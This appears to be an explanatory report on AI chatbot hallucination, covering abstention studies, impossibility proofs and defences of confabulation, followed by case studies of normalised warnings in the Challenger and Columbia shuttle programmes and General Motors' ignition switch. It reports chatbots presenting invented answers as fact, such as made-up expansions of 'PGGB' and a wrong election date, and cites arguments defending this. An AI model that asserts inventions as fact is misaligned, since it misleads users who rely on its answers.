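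The researchers traced the lean to a small group of components, typically about 5 percent of the total. Those in earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, and those in later layers pushed back, often too weakly. A small add-on program that read these components' activity made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own lean did, and wrongly abstained far less often. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failure to poor control rather than a lack of knowledge.

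That is encouraging for anyone who wants to fix assistants, but the experiment was easier than real use. Its questions either had no definite answer or came with a passage that didn't contain the answer. It may be easier for a model to detect that a passage lacks an answer than to detect that it never learned a fact, such as a stranger's birthday.

Abstaining can reduce right answers as well as wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed, and both fell in all four models. Losing right answers discourages adoption of this method as long as most tests reward guessing. Search helps by supplying missing facts, but a model can still guess when the search finds nothing.

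### Proofs that no model can be right about everything

Another group of arguments is meant to apply to every language model, including assistants. These arguments come from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot compute. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that gives an answer to each question, and they assume each question has exactly one correct answer. They count a model as hallucinating if it gets even one question wrong.

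Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof lists all the models in order, and all the possible questions. It defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. In a stronger version, the true answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that number, so the true answer to question 10 differs from the answers of the first ten models. Model 10 is then wrong about question 10 and every question after it, which is an infinite number.

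This proof defines the correct answers as ones the models did not give. It shows that no model can be right under every possible set of correct answers, but not that the questions people actually ask have answers arranged to defeat the model. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they give some natural examples. One is to list every string of n characters that uses only two letters. For 50 characters there are more than a thousand trillion strings, so a model that must finish quickly cannot list them, though it could say that it can't.

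Xu and colleagues accept that a model may refuse any number of questions, and that a model that refuses them all will never hallucinate. They also accept that their general theorem does not apply to a model that draws on outside knowledge, such as a database or a search engine, as many assistants now do.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, repeat the diagonal argument and add one based on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. Suppose a language model made only finitely many mistakes on the task. An engineer could put the right answers to those cases in a table, consult the table first and use the model for the rest, and would then have the program that Turing proved impossible. So the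 model must make infinitely many mistakes. (The paper's separate proof that every model fails infinitely often has a slip in it, since its formula guarantees only one contradiction per model, but Xu and colleagues' construction does establish the result.)

The halting argument requires the model to answer yes or no every time. A system that instead ran the code for an hour, reported that it halts if it stopped in that time, and otherwise answered "unknown" would never be wrong. Mohsin and colleagues object that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness", which is true, but an incomplete answer isn't a false one. The same reply applies to their point that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. A printed encyclopedia has the same limit, and its editors leave out what doesn't fit instead of making up entries.

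A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a user a wrong answer. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) focus on the chance that a user meets an error, because that is what matters to the user. Suppose all possible questions are numbered from zero, and question 0 comes up half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth, and so on. If a model is wrong about every question from number 20 onwards, a user would meet an error only about once in a million questions.

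Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the chance of hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are. The method in their proof stores every question it has seen with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 lower-case letters, so nobody could build a product this way, and Suzuki and colleagues don't suggest it. They assumed nothing about language, to match the theorems they were answering. Real language has patterns that reduce the need for data, but their result does not show that low error rates are practical. It does show that diagonal arguments cannot explain the errors users meet, which should be blamed on the data or the algorithm instead.

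The impossibility proofs mean that a developer can't promise a product that answers every conceivable question correctly. They don't set a minimum error rate for the questions customers ask, and they aren't an excuse for any particular error. Meta's chatbot, for example, got the date of a US election wrong by a day. That date follows from a fixed rule and appears in many documents, so neither Turing's theorem nor a shortage of training text explains the mistake.

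Xu and colleagues argue that, because hallucination is inevitable, language models without outside aids, such as safeguards, a knowledge base or human control, should not make safety-critical decisions automatically. Anyone who cites their theorem to show that hallucination is normal should, to be consistent, accept that recommendation too.

### Variety is not the same as false assertion

Altman defended hallucination by arguing that a model forbidden to say anything uncertain could not offer new ideas. Some mathematics seems to support this. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, and they prove that a model that innovates at all will almost certainly hallucinate, even if it is not calibrated. True statements are rare among all possible statements, and Das and Srivastava assume that the model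 cannot tell which unseen ones are true. Whether it spreads its probability over many unseen statements or concentrates it on a few, it will almost certainly put nearly all of that probability on false ones. If there are at most K true statements and |U| unseen ones, the chance that the model hallucinates is at least 1 − K/|U|, which is very nearly 1.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that a model has no guide to the truth of statements it hasn't seen. That is false for some statements, since a model that has learned to add can give the right answer to a sum it has never seen. The definition of truth is also unusual, because a statement counts as a fact only if it belongs to the source of the training data. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks would be a hallucination, and so would an original line of verse.

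Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment, training very simple text generators on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges then decided whether each new output could pass as a review. Generators that produced new text more often also failed this test more often. But outputs that fail it are garbled and would mislead nobody. Das and Srivastava suggest that their theorem describes innovation without feedback on meaning, and that hallucination might fall while innovation continues where people or programs can evaluate the outputs.

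Kalai and colleagues cite related work on a trade-off between accuracy and breadth. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either generate some invalid text or fail to cover the full range of valid text. A novelist might want that full range, but someone asking about a refund policy wants one valid answer and loses nothing if the model can't produce the rest.

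The temperature setting involves a similar trade-off. Mohsin and colleagues describe output at low temperatures as accurate but repetitive, and output at high temperatures as varied but with more errors. A developer can choose the setting to suit the task, so a tool that answers factual questions doesn't need to have the error rate of one that writes poems.

An invented answer is usually false only because it is presented as fact. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Both were wrong. If the question had been "Make up something that PGGB could stand for", both answers would have been acceptable and the second quite good, because the same words would not have given the user a false belief. Chatbots can therefore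 provide the variety that Altman and Pichai valued without presenting inventions as fact.

### Who checked the inventions

Protein design offers the clearest case of useful "hallucination", a word the researchers chose themselves. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) began with random sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and fed each one to a neural network that predicts a protein's shape. The first predictions were blurry. The researchers then altered the sequences repeatedly, favouring changes that sharpened the predicted shape, until they had new proteins unlike the natural ones the network had trained on.

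The team had bacteria produce 129 of the invented proteins in the laboratory, and 27 of them, about a fifth, behaved in solution as the predictions implied. They worked out the full structure of three, and all three closely matched the design. Having a fifth of the designs pass the first check is a good result for proposals, though it would be terrible if they had been meant as answers. The failures took up laboratory time but misled nobody, because the team treated every design as a guess until an experiment supported it. The system also produced sequences to try, whereas a chatbot makes statements about the world, so its success is little evidence about whether a chatbot's false statements are useful.

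Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) defend false statements by language models more directly in *Confabulation*. "Confabulation" is a psychological term for filling gaps in memory with invented material that the speaker believes. The researchers compared hallucinated and accurate chatbot answers from existing datasets built to test hallucination. The hallucinated answers read more like stories and were more coherent. The researchers argue that people use stories to make sense of events, so a tendency to confabulate may be closely tied to the ability to tell a coherent story.

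This is evidence about style. The people who built the collections had checked which answers were false, but the study did not test whether false answers left readers better off. The finding could equally be an argument against hallucination, since a false answer that reads like a good story may be harder to doubt. The same quality would be welcome in a novelist's assistant, where the truth of the text hardly matters.

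Soundslice is the only case here in which a chatbot's plain factual error led to something useful. Holovaty checked ChatGPT's claim against what his own software could do. The company and later users benefited, but the first users had opened accounts for a function that did not exist.

The false claim was useful only as evidence that people wanted the function. An accurate reply that Soundslice could not import tablature might have led some users to ask for it, but it might just as easily have sent them elsewhere. Holovaty's response made sense because the tool was worth having and cheap enough to build, but a company could not respond to an invented drug dose by making it true.

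The effort needed to check the output separates these cases better than its originality does. A user can reject a dull presentation title at a glance. Testing a protein takes weeks in a laboratory, but the laboratory was going to do that work anyway. With a factual question, the user often has to look up the answer to check it, in which case the chatbot has saved no time.

### Where "it is a feature" is true

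Karpathy's statement is the most accurate of the developers' statements because he separated the base model from the assistant. A base model has to produce some falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern, and it is useful only because it continues text in plausible ways. Pichai was right that the same tendency is useful when a model writes a poem. For an assistant answering a factual question, hallucination is "inherent" only in the weak sense that no system can answer everything. The assistant can in principle avoid false answers by declining to answer some questions. It is still uncertain how far current methods can reduce the number it has to decline.

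Microsoft's description of AI output as "usefully wrong" fits drafts whose author knows the facts, and Orlick's description of hallucination as an "added bonus" fits marketing slogans. Neither fits claims to customers about what a product does, even though the same software may write a slogan and such a claim in one paragraph.

The claim that failures are informative applies most widely, since even a harmful error can show engineers what to repair. But an error is informative only if someone recognises it as one.

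## How do engineering organisations come to treat warnings as normal?

Engineers can recognise an error, investigate it and still come to treat it as normal. The best-documented case is the Space Shuttle's O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Inspectors had been finding damage to these seals for more than four years, and each time NASA and its contractor found a reason to keep flying. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident gives the fullest account of those reasons in its *Report to the President* (1986). The sociologist Diane Vaughan later used the case to develop her theory of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

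### What the design required

Two solid rocket boosters, each a stack of steel cases filled with propellant, helped launch the Shuttle. Morton Thiokol built their motors under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran round every joint between cases to keep the hot gas in, and putty shielded them from the heat. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty towards the rings and compress the air in between, which would force the primary ring into the gap and seal it. The secondary ring was a backup in case the primary ring failed.

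According to the Presidential Commission, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them, so the design allowed no erosion. A 1977 NASA rule also required most Shuttle systems to be at least "fail-safe", meaning the mission could still end safely after one failure.

In a test that year, engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint was designed to close under pressure, but it opened by as much as 0.052 inch, which could pull the metal away from the secondary ring. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought it would, and wrote that making no change to the design was "unacceptable". NASA later adopted larger O-rings and thicker shims (metal strips that tightened the joint) but kept the basic design.

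In 1980 NASA listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", where 1 meant that a failure could destroy the vehicle and R meant that there was a backup. But in the same entry NASA acknowledged that nobody knew whether the backup, a secondary ring, would seal once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. After further tests, Marshall removed the R in December 1982.

The new classification was more cautious, but it changed very little. The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, so NASA approved a waiver, or formal exception, a few days before the next launch. Managers still believed the secondary ring would work in nearly all cases, and some documents listed the joint as 1R long afterwards. The stricter status did not make people more careful, because they did not quite believe it and the waiver meant they did not have to act on it.

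### How NASA accepted each finding

After the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found erosion 0.053 inch deep on a primary O-ring, the deepest they ever found on a primary ring between two cases. Thiokol suspected that hot gas had come through a hole in the putty and struck the ring as a narrow jet. Nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the next flight or entered it in Marshall's system for tracking problems.

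In February 1984, shuttle flight 41-B damaged two primary O-rings, one between cases and one where the nozzle joined the motor. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. It calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had still held a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. Marshall concluded in its tracking entry that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches." Senior managers approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". In effect, the limit on erosion had moved from zero to 0.090 inch. NASA headquarters also asked for a formal review of the joints, but did not get the final response until August 1985.

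Some of the damage came from a safety check. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they held. At low pressure the putty could hide a leak, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty. In the nozzle joints, the rings had problems on 12 percent of flights after tests at 50 pounds, 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. Engineers at both organisations understood the connection. They had an engineering reason to accept more erosion, because the stronger test gave better evidence that the rings could seal. But the test also gave them a familiar explanation for damage that might have another cause.

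Cold was one such cause. Flight 51-C took off in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature so far. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two joints between cases, and for the first time the heat affected a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said the grease between the rings was black "just like coal". Thiokol reported that cold made such leaks more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, and called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable." Its analysis filled 18 pages at one level of review. For the top level, managers cut it to one page and left out temperature. One reason that page listed for accepting the risk was "redundancy", the backup that NASA had officially stopped relying on in 1982.

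In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B. The primary ring had never sealed and had eroded to a depth of 0.171 inch. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which formally blocked further flights, but he waived it for each of the next six. He reasoned that the calculated maximum erosion of 0.090 inch applied only to rings that sealed. He also believed that a leak check at 100 psi had missed a defective ring and that checks at 200 psi would catch the next one. He put no constraint on the joints between cases. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other.

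That August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good secondary seal between cases was "most critical", but that it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the joint. One of its engineers, Robert Ebeling, was so frustrated by delays that he began a report in October with the word "HELP!" In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close problem reports that had been open for six months or more, and Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a request to close the one on the joint problem. When the Commission's chairman asked why he would close a problem that nobody had fixed, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy called the closure an error and said it was why nobody raised the launch constraint in the review of Challenger's flight.

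### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA and recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. Part of their evidence was a bench test of whether a squeezed ring would spring back fast enough to stay in contact with the metal as the metal moved away. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. In a real joint the ring had to seal in a fraction of a second.

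George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Thiokol's team then left the call to confer. According to the Commission's account of the testimony, Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and Thiokol reversed its recommendation. Lund later said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", whereas at earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready.

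The engineers could not prove it, partly because the participants compared only the flights with damage. One of those flights had leaked at 75°F, and the comparison showed no clear effect of temperature. The Commission included the undamaged flights as well. Of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, three had heat damage or leakage in the joints between cases, whereas all four flights at 63°F or colder did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage or leakage is about 1 in 300.

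The higher leak-check pressure does not account for the pattern. NASA's records show 15 flights for which technicians had checked all these joints at 200 pounds per square inch. All four cold flights in that group had trouble, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F when it took off. The Commission concluded that the seals in a joint of its right-hand booster had failed.

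### Feynman and the "safety factor of three"

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised one argument for accepting the damage. Officials had noted that the erosion on flight 51-C reached only a third of the ring's radius, while in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius. They concluded that they had "a safety factor of three."

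A safety factor is spare strength. Engineers may design a bridge to carry a certain load without any beam cracking, then make it strong enough for three times that load in case the traffic is heavier or the steel weaker than they expect. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, Feynman says the bridge had no safety factor at all, even though it is still standing, because the design has already failed under the load it was meant to carry. Similarly, the designers of the O-rings had intended no erosion, so the erosion was evidence that they did not understand the joint, and nobody could be sure that the next flight would not erode a ring three times as deeply.

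Even if one accepts the idea of a margin, its size depended on which numbers were compared. Mulloy told the Commission that rings had sealed in tests with 0.125 inch missing, and that the worst erosion in the joints between case segments was 0.053 inch, which gives a factor of about 2.4. But at the 1984 reviews NASA had compared a predicted worst case of 0.090 inch with a tested 0.095 inch, a margin of less than 6 percent. And the nozzle ring from flight 51-B had lost 0.171 inch, more than the tests had shown a ring could lose and still seal.

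The predictions were also unreliable. Thiokol's model assumed that erosion was proportional to the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring. The exponent came from fitting a line to data on a similar material, not from an understanding of how the rubber burned. Feynman pointed out that some of the data points lay at twice the fitted value, so a ring predicted to erode by 0.090 inch could easily erode by 0.180 inch.

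Feynman also compared the reliance on earlier flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort for the next. The 24 successful flights were some evidence of safety, but not much. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, roughly what NASA's working engineers estimated, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be 79 percent. Such a record is also statistically compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 9 per flight. It could not support management's figure of 1 in 100,000, and it contained no flight as cold as Challenger's last. (Feynman found a similar slackening in the rules for cracked turbine blades in the main engines.)

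### Vaughan's theory

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she first thought the Challenger disaster was a case of misconduct. She worked from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and from transcripts of 160 official interviews. More than a year into the project, she discovered that the three "rule violations" she had chosen to study closely complied with NASA's rules. She abandoned her hypothesis and started again by asking what the decisions had meant to the people who made them.

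Vaughan's theory has three parts. The first, "the production of culture", is how a group builds up a shared belief about what is safe. Engineers find an anomaly and treat it as a possible sign of danger. They analyse it, conclude that the risk is acceptable, and set a numerical limit. The Shuttle flies and returns, and the decision becomes a precedent, so they compare the next anomaly with that limit instead of the original design. After flight 41-B, for example, they asked whether erosion would stay below 0.090 inch, rather than why there was any erosion. Each step was small, but together they amounted to what Vaughan calls "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

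The warnings were also easy to discount. Some were mixed, because several clean flights might follow a damaged one and make the latest repair look successful. Others seemed weak because they came from conditions nobody expected to recur, such as the record cold before 51-C. Still others seemed routine because damage had become frequent.

Vaughan's second concept, "the culture of production", explains why the cycle continued. Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budget and judged the Shuttle by its efficiency, so managers and engineers came to see compromises between safety, cost and schedule as an ordinary part of their work. One manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because losing a parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, while eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences."

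The third part, "structural secrecy", explains why nobody stepped in. Vaughan uses the term to mean that an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is without anyone deliberately concealing it. The lowest level of review involved day-long arguments and thick packs of charts, while the top level received two pages and spent ten minutes on them. Safety inspectors depended on the engineers to tell them what was serious. The night before the launch, the Marshall manager Stanley Reinartz decided not to tell the senior launch officials about the teleconference, and Mulloy considered the issue settled at his level.

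The "deviance" in Vaughan's theory is the O-rings' departure from their expected performance. In her view, the staff followed procedure. Popular summaries often miss this distinction. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, for example, describes the deviations as departures from safety protocols. An auditor who looked only for broken rules would miss the process Vaughan describes.

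The words "acceptable risk", she also notes, appeared in the risk assessments for parts throughout the Shuttle, because NASA's procedure required engineers to judge whatever risks remained after they had done all they could. "Catastrophe" was a formal category too, and more than 700 parts shared the boosters' ranking. Both terms had lost their force through repetition, so people who were really worried talked about having "a bad day" instead. Alarming official terms therefore don't protect an organisation if its staff use them every day.

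### Did managers knowingly gamble?

The rival explanation is that managers knew the danger and took a chance to keep to the schedule. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission as concluding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The words in brackets allow for managers who did not know of the danger and so could not have knowingly taken a chance. According to Vaughan, the press turned the official findings into a story of calculating, unscrupulous managers.

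Her best evidence against that story is that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the charts that accepted erosion on earlier flights. In testimony that supports her, Boisjoly told the Commission that tests showing the rings kept contact in the first 170 milliseconds had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". He objected that night because the cold took the flight outside those circumstances. Vaughan also argues that hindsight skewed the inquiry. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch.

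Vaughan rejects Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because the engineers had analysed the damage and believed it was safe to fly. But Feynman also wrote that officials had "fooled themselves", which does not describe a deliberate gamble. He and Vaughan would both be right if those involved sincerely believed a bad argument, since he was judging whether their reasoning was sound while she was explaining why they found it convincing.

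### Objections to Vaughan

Boisjoly, who had fought the launch harder than anyone, read Vaughan's manuscript and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He felt that her explanation left him no capacity to act. Vaughan argues that replacing individuals would not prevent another accident, because new people in the same jobs would face the same pressures. She predicted one before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Her argument is a good reason to reform the organisation, but it doesn't show that individuals like Reinartz, who could have telephoned his superior, had no choice.

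Vaughan's claim that "rules were not violated" is also too strong. She is right that a waiver was a signed, legitimate document, but under Marshall's own definition a launch constraint stayed in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had reason to think it would not occur on the next flight, and nozzle damage kept occurring. The Commission also found that NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of this one.

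Vaughan probably also plays down some of the warnings. She treats Boisjoly's 1985 memo about a possible catastrophe as a routine statement of the part's official category. NASA's managers may have understood the word "catastrophe" that way, but the memo, which he sent to Thiokol's head of engineering, also describes his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. Vaughan also accuses the Commission of misreporting Ray's 1977 memo as a rejection of the design, when Ray had rejected only the option of changing nothing. The Commission's chapter on the history of the joint reports Ray's words correctly. It also quotes a 1979 memo, written by Ray and signed by a colleague, that calls Thiokol's position on the adequacy of the design "completely unacceptable".

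*NASA Cultures*, a section of a NASA history volume, contrasts Vaughan's account with one by Brown, a historian of technology, who finds signs of a growing separation between managers and engineers in the official reports on three NASA accidents. Vaughan stresses what the two groups shared, since most of the managers had trained as engineers. The episode of Lund's two hats fits Brown's view better, but the years of joint decisions before it fit Vaughan's. *NASA Cultures* also cites La Porte, a political scientist, who warns that "organizational culture" is a "slippery concept". If almost anything can count as culture, it is hard to say what evidence would disprove a cultural explanation.

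### Near misses in experiments

Experiments can test part of the theory without the complications of a real organisation. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) proposed that organisations learn from obvious failures but not from near misses, because people count a near miss as a success and so feel safer. They distinguish this felt risk from calculated risk, so after a near miss someone could give the same odds as before and still be more willing to go ahead.

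In one of their experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups information about past failures, but gave only one group an additional paragraph about near misses. Neither group had a launch schedule to meet or a superior to please, so a difference in their decisions can be attributed to that paragraph.

They studied this further with Matthew Cronin in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger of later hazards and take more risk, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. The word "attenuate" in the paper's title indicates that near misses can also make people more cautious. The finding is direct evidence that how people interpret a failure can affect their caution, even when the failure itself is the same.

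The nozzle joint from 51-B could be taken as evidence either that the joint was unsafe or that its backup worked. The primary ring had failed completely, and only the secondary ring had kept the gas in. Mulloy at first took this as a warning and imposed the constraint. Yet within two months the briefing for headquarters included the assurance that the secondary seal in the nozzle "will seal and will not erode through".

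The experiments are limited as evidence about organisations because reading a scenario and making a choice is very different from years of flight reviews among specialist colleagues. Expertise might protect engineers from the effect, or a long run of successes might make it stronger. The experiments do suggest that people can draw false comfort from a lucky escape without production pressure or structural secrecy, although both may make the mistake harder to correct.

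### How strong is the causal evidence?

The evidence that NASA and Thiokol came to accept more and more damage is very strong, because they recorded their reasons at the time and the account does not depend on memories after the accident. The evidence that this history contributed to the launch is also good. Mulloy relied on the earlier rationale for flying during the teleconference, and Thiokol's managers cited the ring that had sealed with 0.125 inch missing. Marshall's director testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers opposed it, though this is easy to claim in hindsight.

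Vaughan argues that budget pressure, precedent and filtered information produced the disaster in combination, and that no single factor was enough. One accident is not enough to test that claim, because all three factors were present. A test would need comparable programmes in which one of them was missing.

Studying accidents also leaves out the cases in which accepting an anomaly caused no harm. NASA flew with "acceptable" anomalies on many parts of the Shuttle, and most of them never destroyed anything. Vaughan notes in her chapter of *NASA Cultures* that NASA did halt flights to fix problems it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. Nobody can calculate how much accepting anomalies raises the risk of disaster without knowing how often organisations do so and come to no harm.

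A 2023 review by Sedlar and co-authors covered 33 studies of normalization of deviance, which makes it unlikely that the pattern is peculiar to NASA. But if researchers choose their cases because something went wrong, adding more cases cannot supply the missing comparison.

Milder wording did not lead NASA to start accepting erosion, but it later took the place of the analysis. In 1981 NASA did not even enter the damage in its tracking system, and in 1984 the calculation came before the verdict of "acceptable". In February 1985 senior reviewers saw one page describing the risk as acceptable and referring them to the 1984 decision, but they did not see the warning about cold.

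## What happens to error reports when a defect gets a milder name?

Putting a problem in a milder category can change who has to explain it and by when, and so prevent an investigation even if nobody intends that. NASA did this with foam that fell off the Space Shuttle's fuel tank, and General Motors did it with a faulty ignition switch. Tesla did the opposite in 2022, when it recalled cars over a driving function that worked as designed.

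### A loss that the design rules forbade

The Space Shuttle's external fuel tank was coated in foam that kept its very cold propellants from boiling and ice from forming on the outside. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of this foam struck its left wing. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's original requirements allowed no debris from the critical part of the tank, except what heating would normally wear away. Designers assumed only tiny pieces would hit the shuttle. They required its heat shield to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a table. On the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers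 said they would have had trouble clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known about the debris in advance. Debris damaged the shuttle on every later flight.

Each safe landing made the foam seem less alarming, much as earlier flights had made O-ring erosion seem normal before Challenger. NASA staff came to describe the strikes as "in-family" and, from 1990, as a "turnaround" issue, meaning a matter of getting the shuttle ready for its next flight. Some of the labels they used had formal definitions:

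- **In-family:** a reportable problem that NASA had already experienced, analysed and understood. Performance outside the limits could also qualify if the programme specifically approved it.
- **Accepted risk:** a threat that NASA knew and understood but could not completely eliminate, arising from circumstances it considered unlikely to recur.
- **No safety-of-flight issue:** a threat that NASA knew and understood, and that did not endanger the crew or the vehicle.

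All three definitions required NASA to understand the threat, but it did not know why the foam came off. An accepted risk also had to be unlikely to recur, but the Board found seven losses from the left bipod ramp in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one in ten. The ramp was a piece of foam, shaped by hand, at one of the points where the tank joined the shuttle. In 1992, one NASA office closed its report on a foam loss as an "accepted risk", which means there is a threat, while another closed its report on the same loss as "no safety-of-flight issue", which means there is none.

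The word "turnaround" drew attention to the damaged tiles and away from the tank. NASA had already focused on the tiles instead of the tank in 1983, after a 19-by-12-inch piece of the ramp came off. It closed the problem once technicians had repaired the tiles, and its launch paperwork for the next flight did not mention correcting the foam loss.

### The anomaly that became an "action"

NASA's formal class for a serious problem was "In-Flight Anomaly". Once a problem had that status, a specific part of the organisation had to resolve it before the next launch or prove it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. NASA had given this status to every earlier loss of foam from the bipod ramp that it knew about.

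On 7 October 2002, during flight STS-112, a piece of the ramp measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off, hit one of the boosters and tore a hole 3 inches deep in its insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. The senior panel that made the decision declined, and instead gave the tank's managers an "action", a task to find the root cause and propose a fix.

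The task sounds much like what an anomaly would have required, but the next launch didn't depend on it. NASA planned to launch that flight, STS-113, on 10 November, and the answer wasn't due until 5 December. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's planned return, so NASA had cleared two missions to fly before anyone had to explain the foam.

At the readiness review for STS-113, on 31 October, the tank's manager showed slides concluding that the tank was "safe to fly with no new concerns". One reason was that the design of the ramp had not changed, but it had. The participants discussed whether to label the foam an accepted risk or no safety-of-flight issue, and chose accepted risk. That label was more candid because it admitted a threat. But it also implied that NASA fully knew the circumstances behind the threat, while the tank's managers still had an open task to discover them.

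Columbia's own readiness review did not discuss the loss. The rules did not require it to, because the loss was classified only as an "action". The Board believes managers might have taken the strike on Columbia more seriously if they had discussed the loss.

A stricter label did not help during the flight. The contractor's engineers first classed the strike on Columbia as "out-of-family", meaning outside NASA's experience. Under standing procedures, the group analysing it should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined responsibilities and working under the Shuttle's managers. Instead it became a "Debris Assessment Team", whose only guidance was the date its results were due. NASA staff made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers chose not to obtain any.

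Classifying the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly might not have saved Columbia either. In 1992 NASA launched a mission while a foam anomaly from the previous one was still open. After a flight in 1997, it left another open through nine more missions while engineers thinned the foam and drilled vent holes in it. NASA then closed the problem as an accepted risk, although shedding had only fallen back to its usual level. The formal class did at least keep people working on the tank, whereas NASA made no changes to the tank between STS-112 and Columbia's final flight.

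According to the Board, the schedule appears to have influenced the choice of label. STS-113 had to collect a space station crew before they exceeded a 180-day limit in orbit, and NASA's leaders were pressing to launch a section of the station by 19 February 2004. The label "In-Flight Anomaly" would have required an answer within about a month. If the Board is right, NASA chose the milder label partly because of the pressure to fly, and that choice removed the deadline.

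### "Customer convenience" at General Motors

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.2 million cars in the United States because their ignition switches turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a jolt could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut power steering and power brakes, and could keep the airbags from deploying in a crash. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by September 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) put the number of deaths at 124 or more.

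GM had known for more than nine years that the key could turn. Its internal chronology, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) published, lists a report from 29 October 2004 that the key "may turn while driving". GM closed the report without action, using a code that meant the part met requirements.

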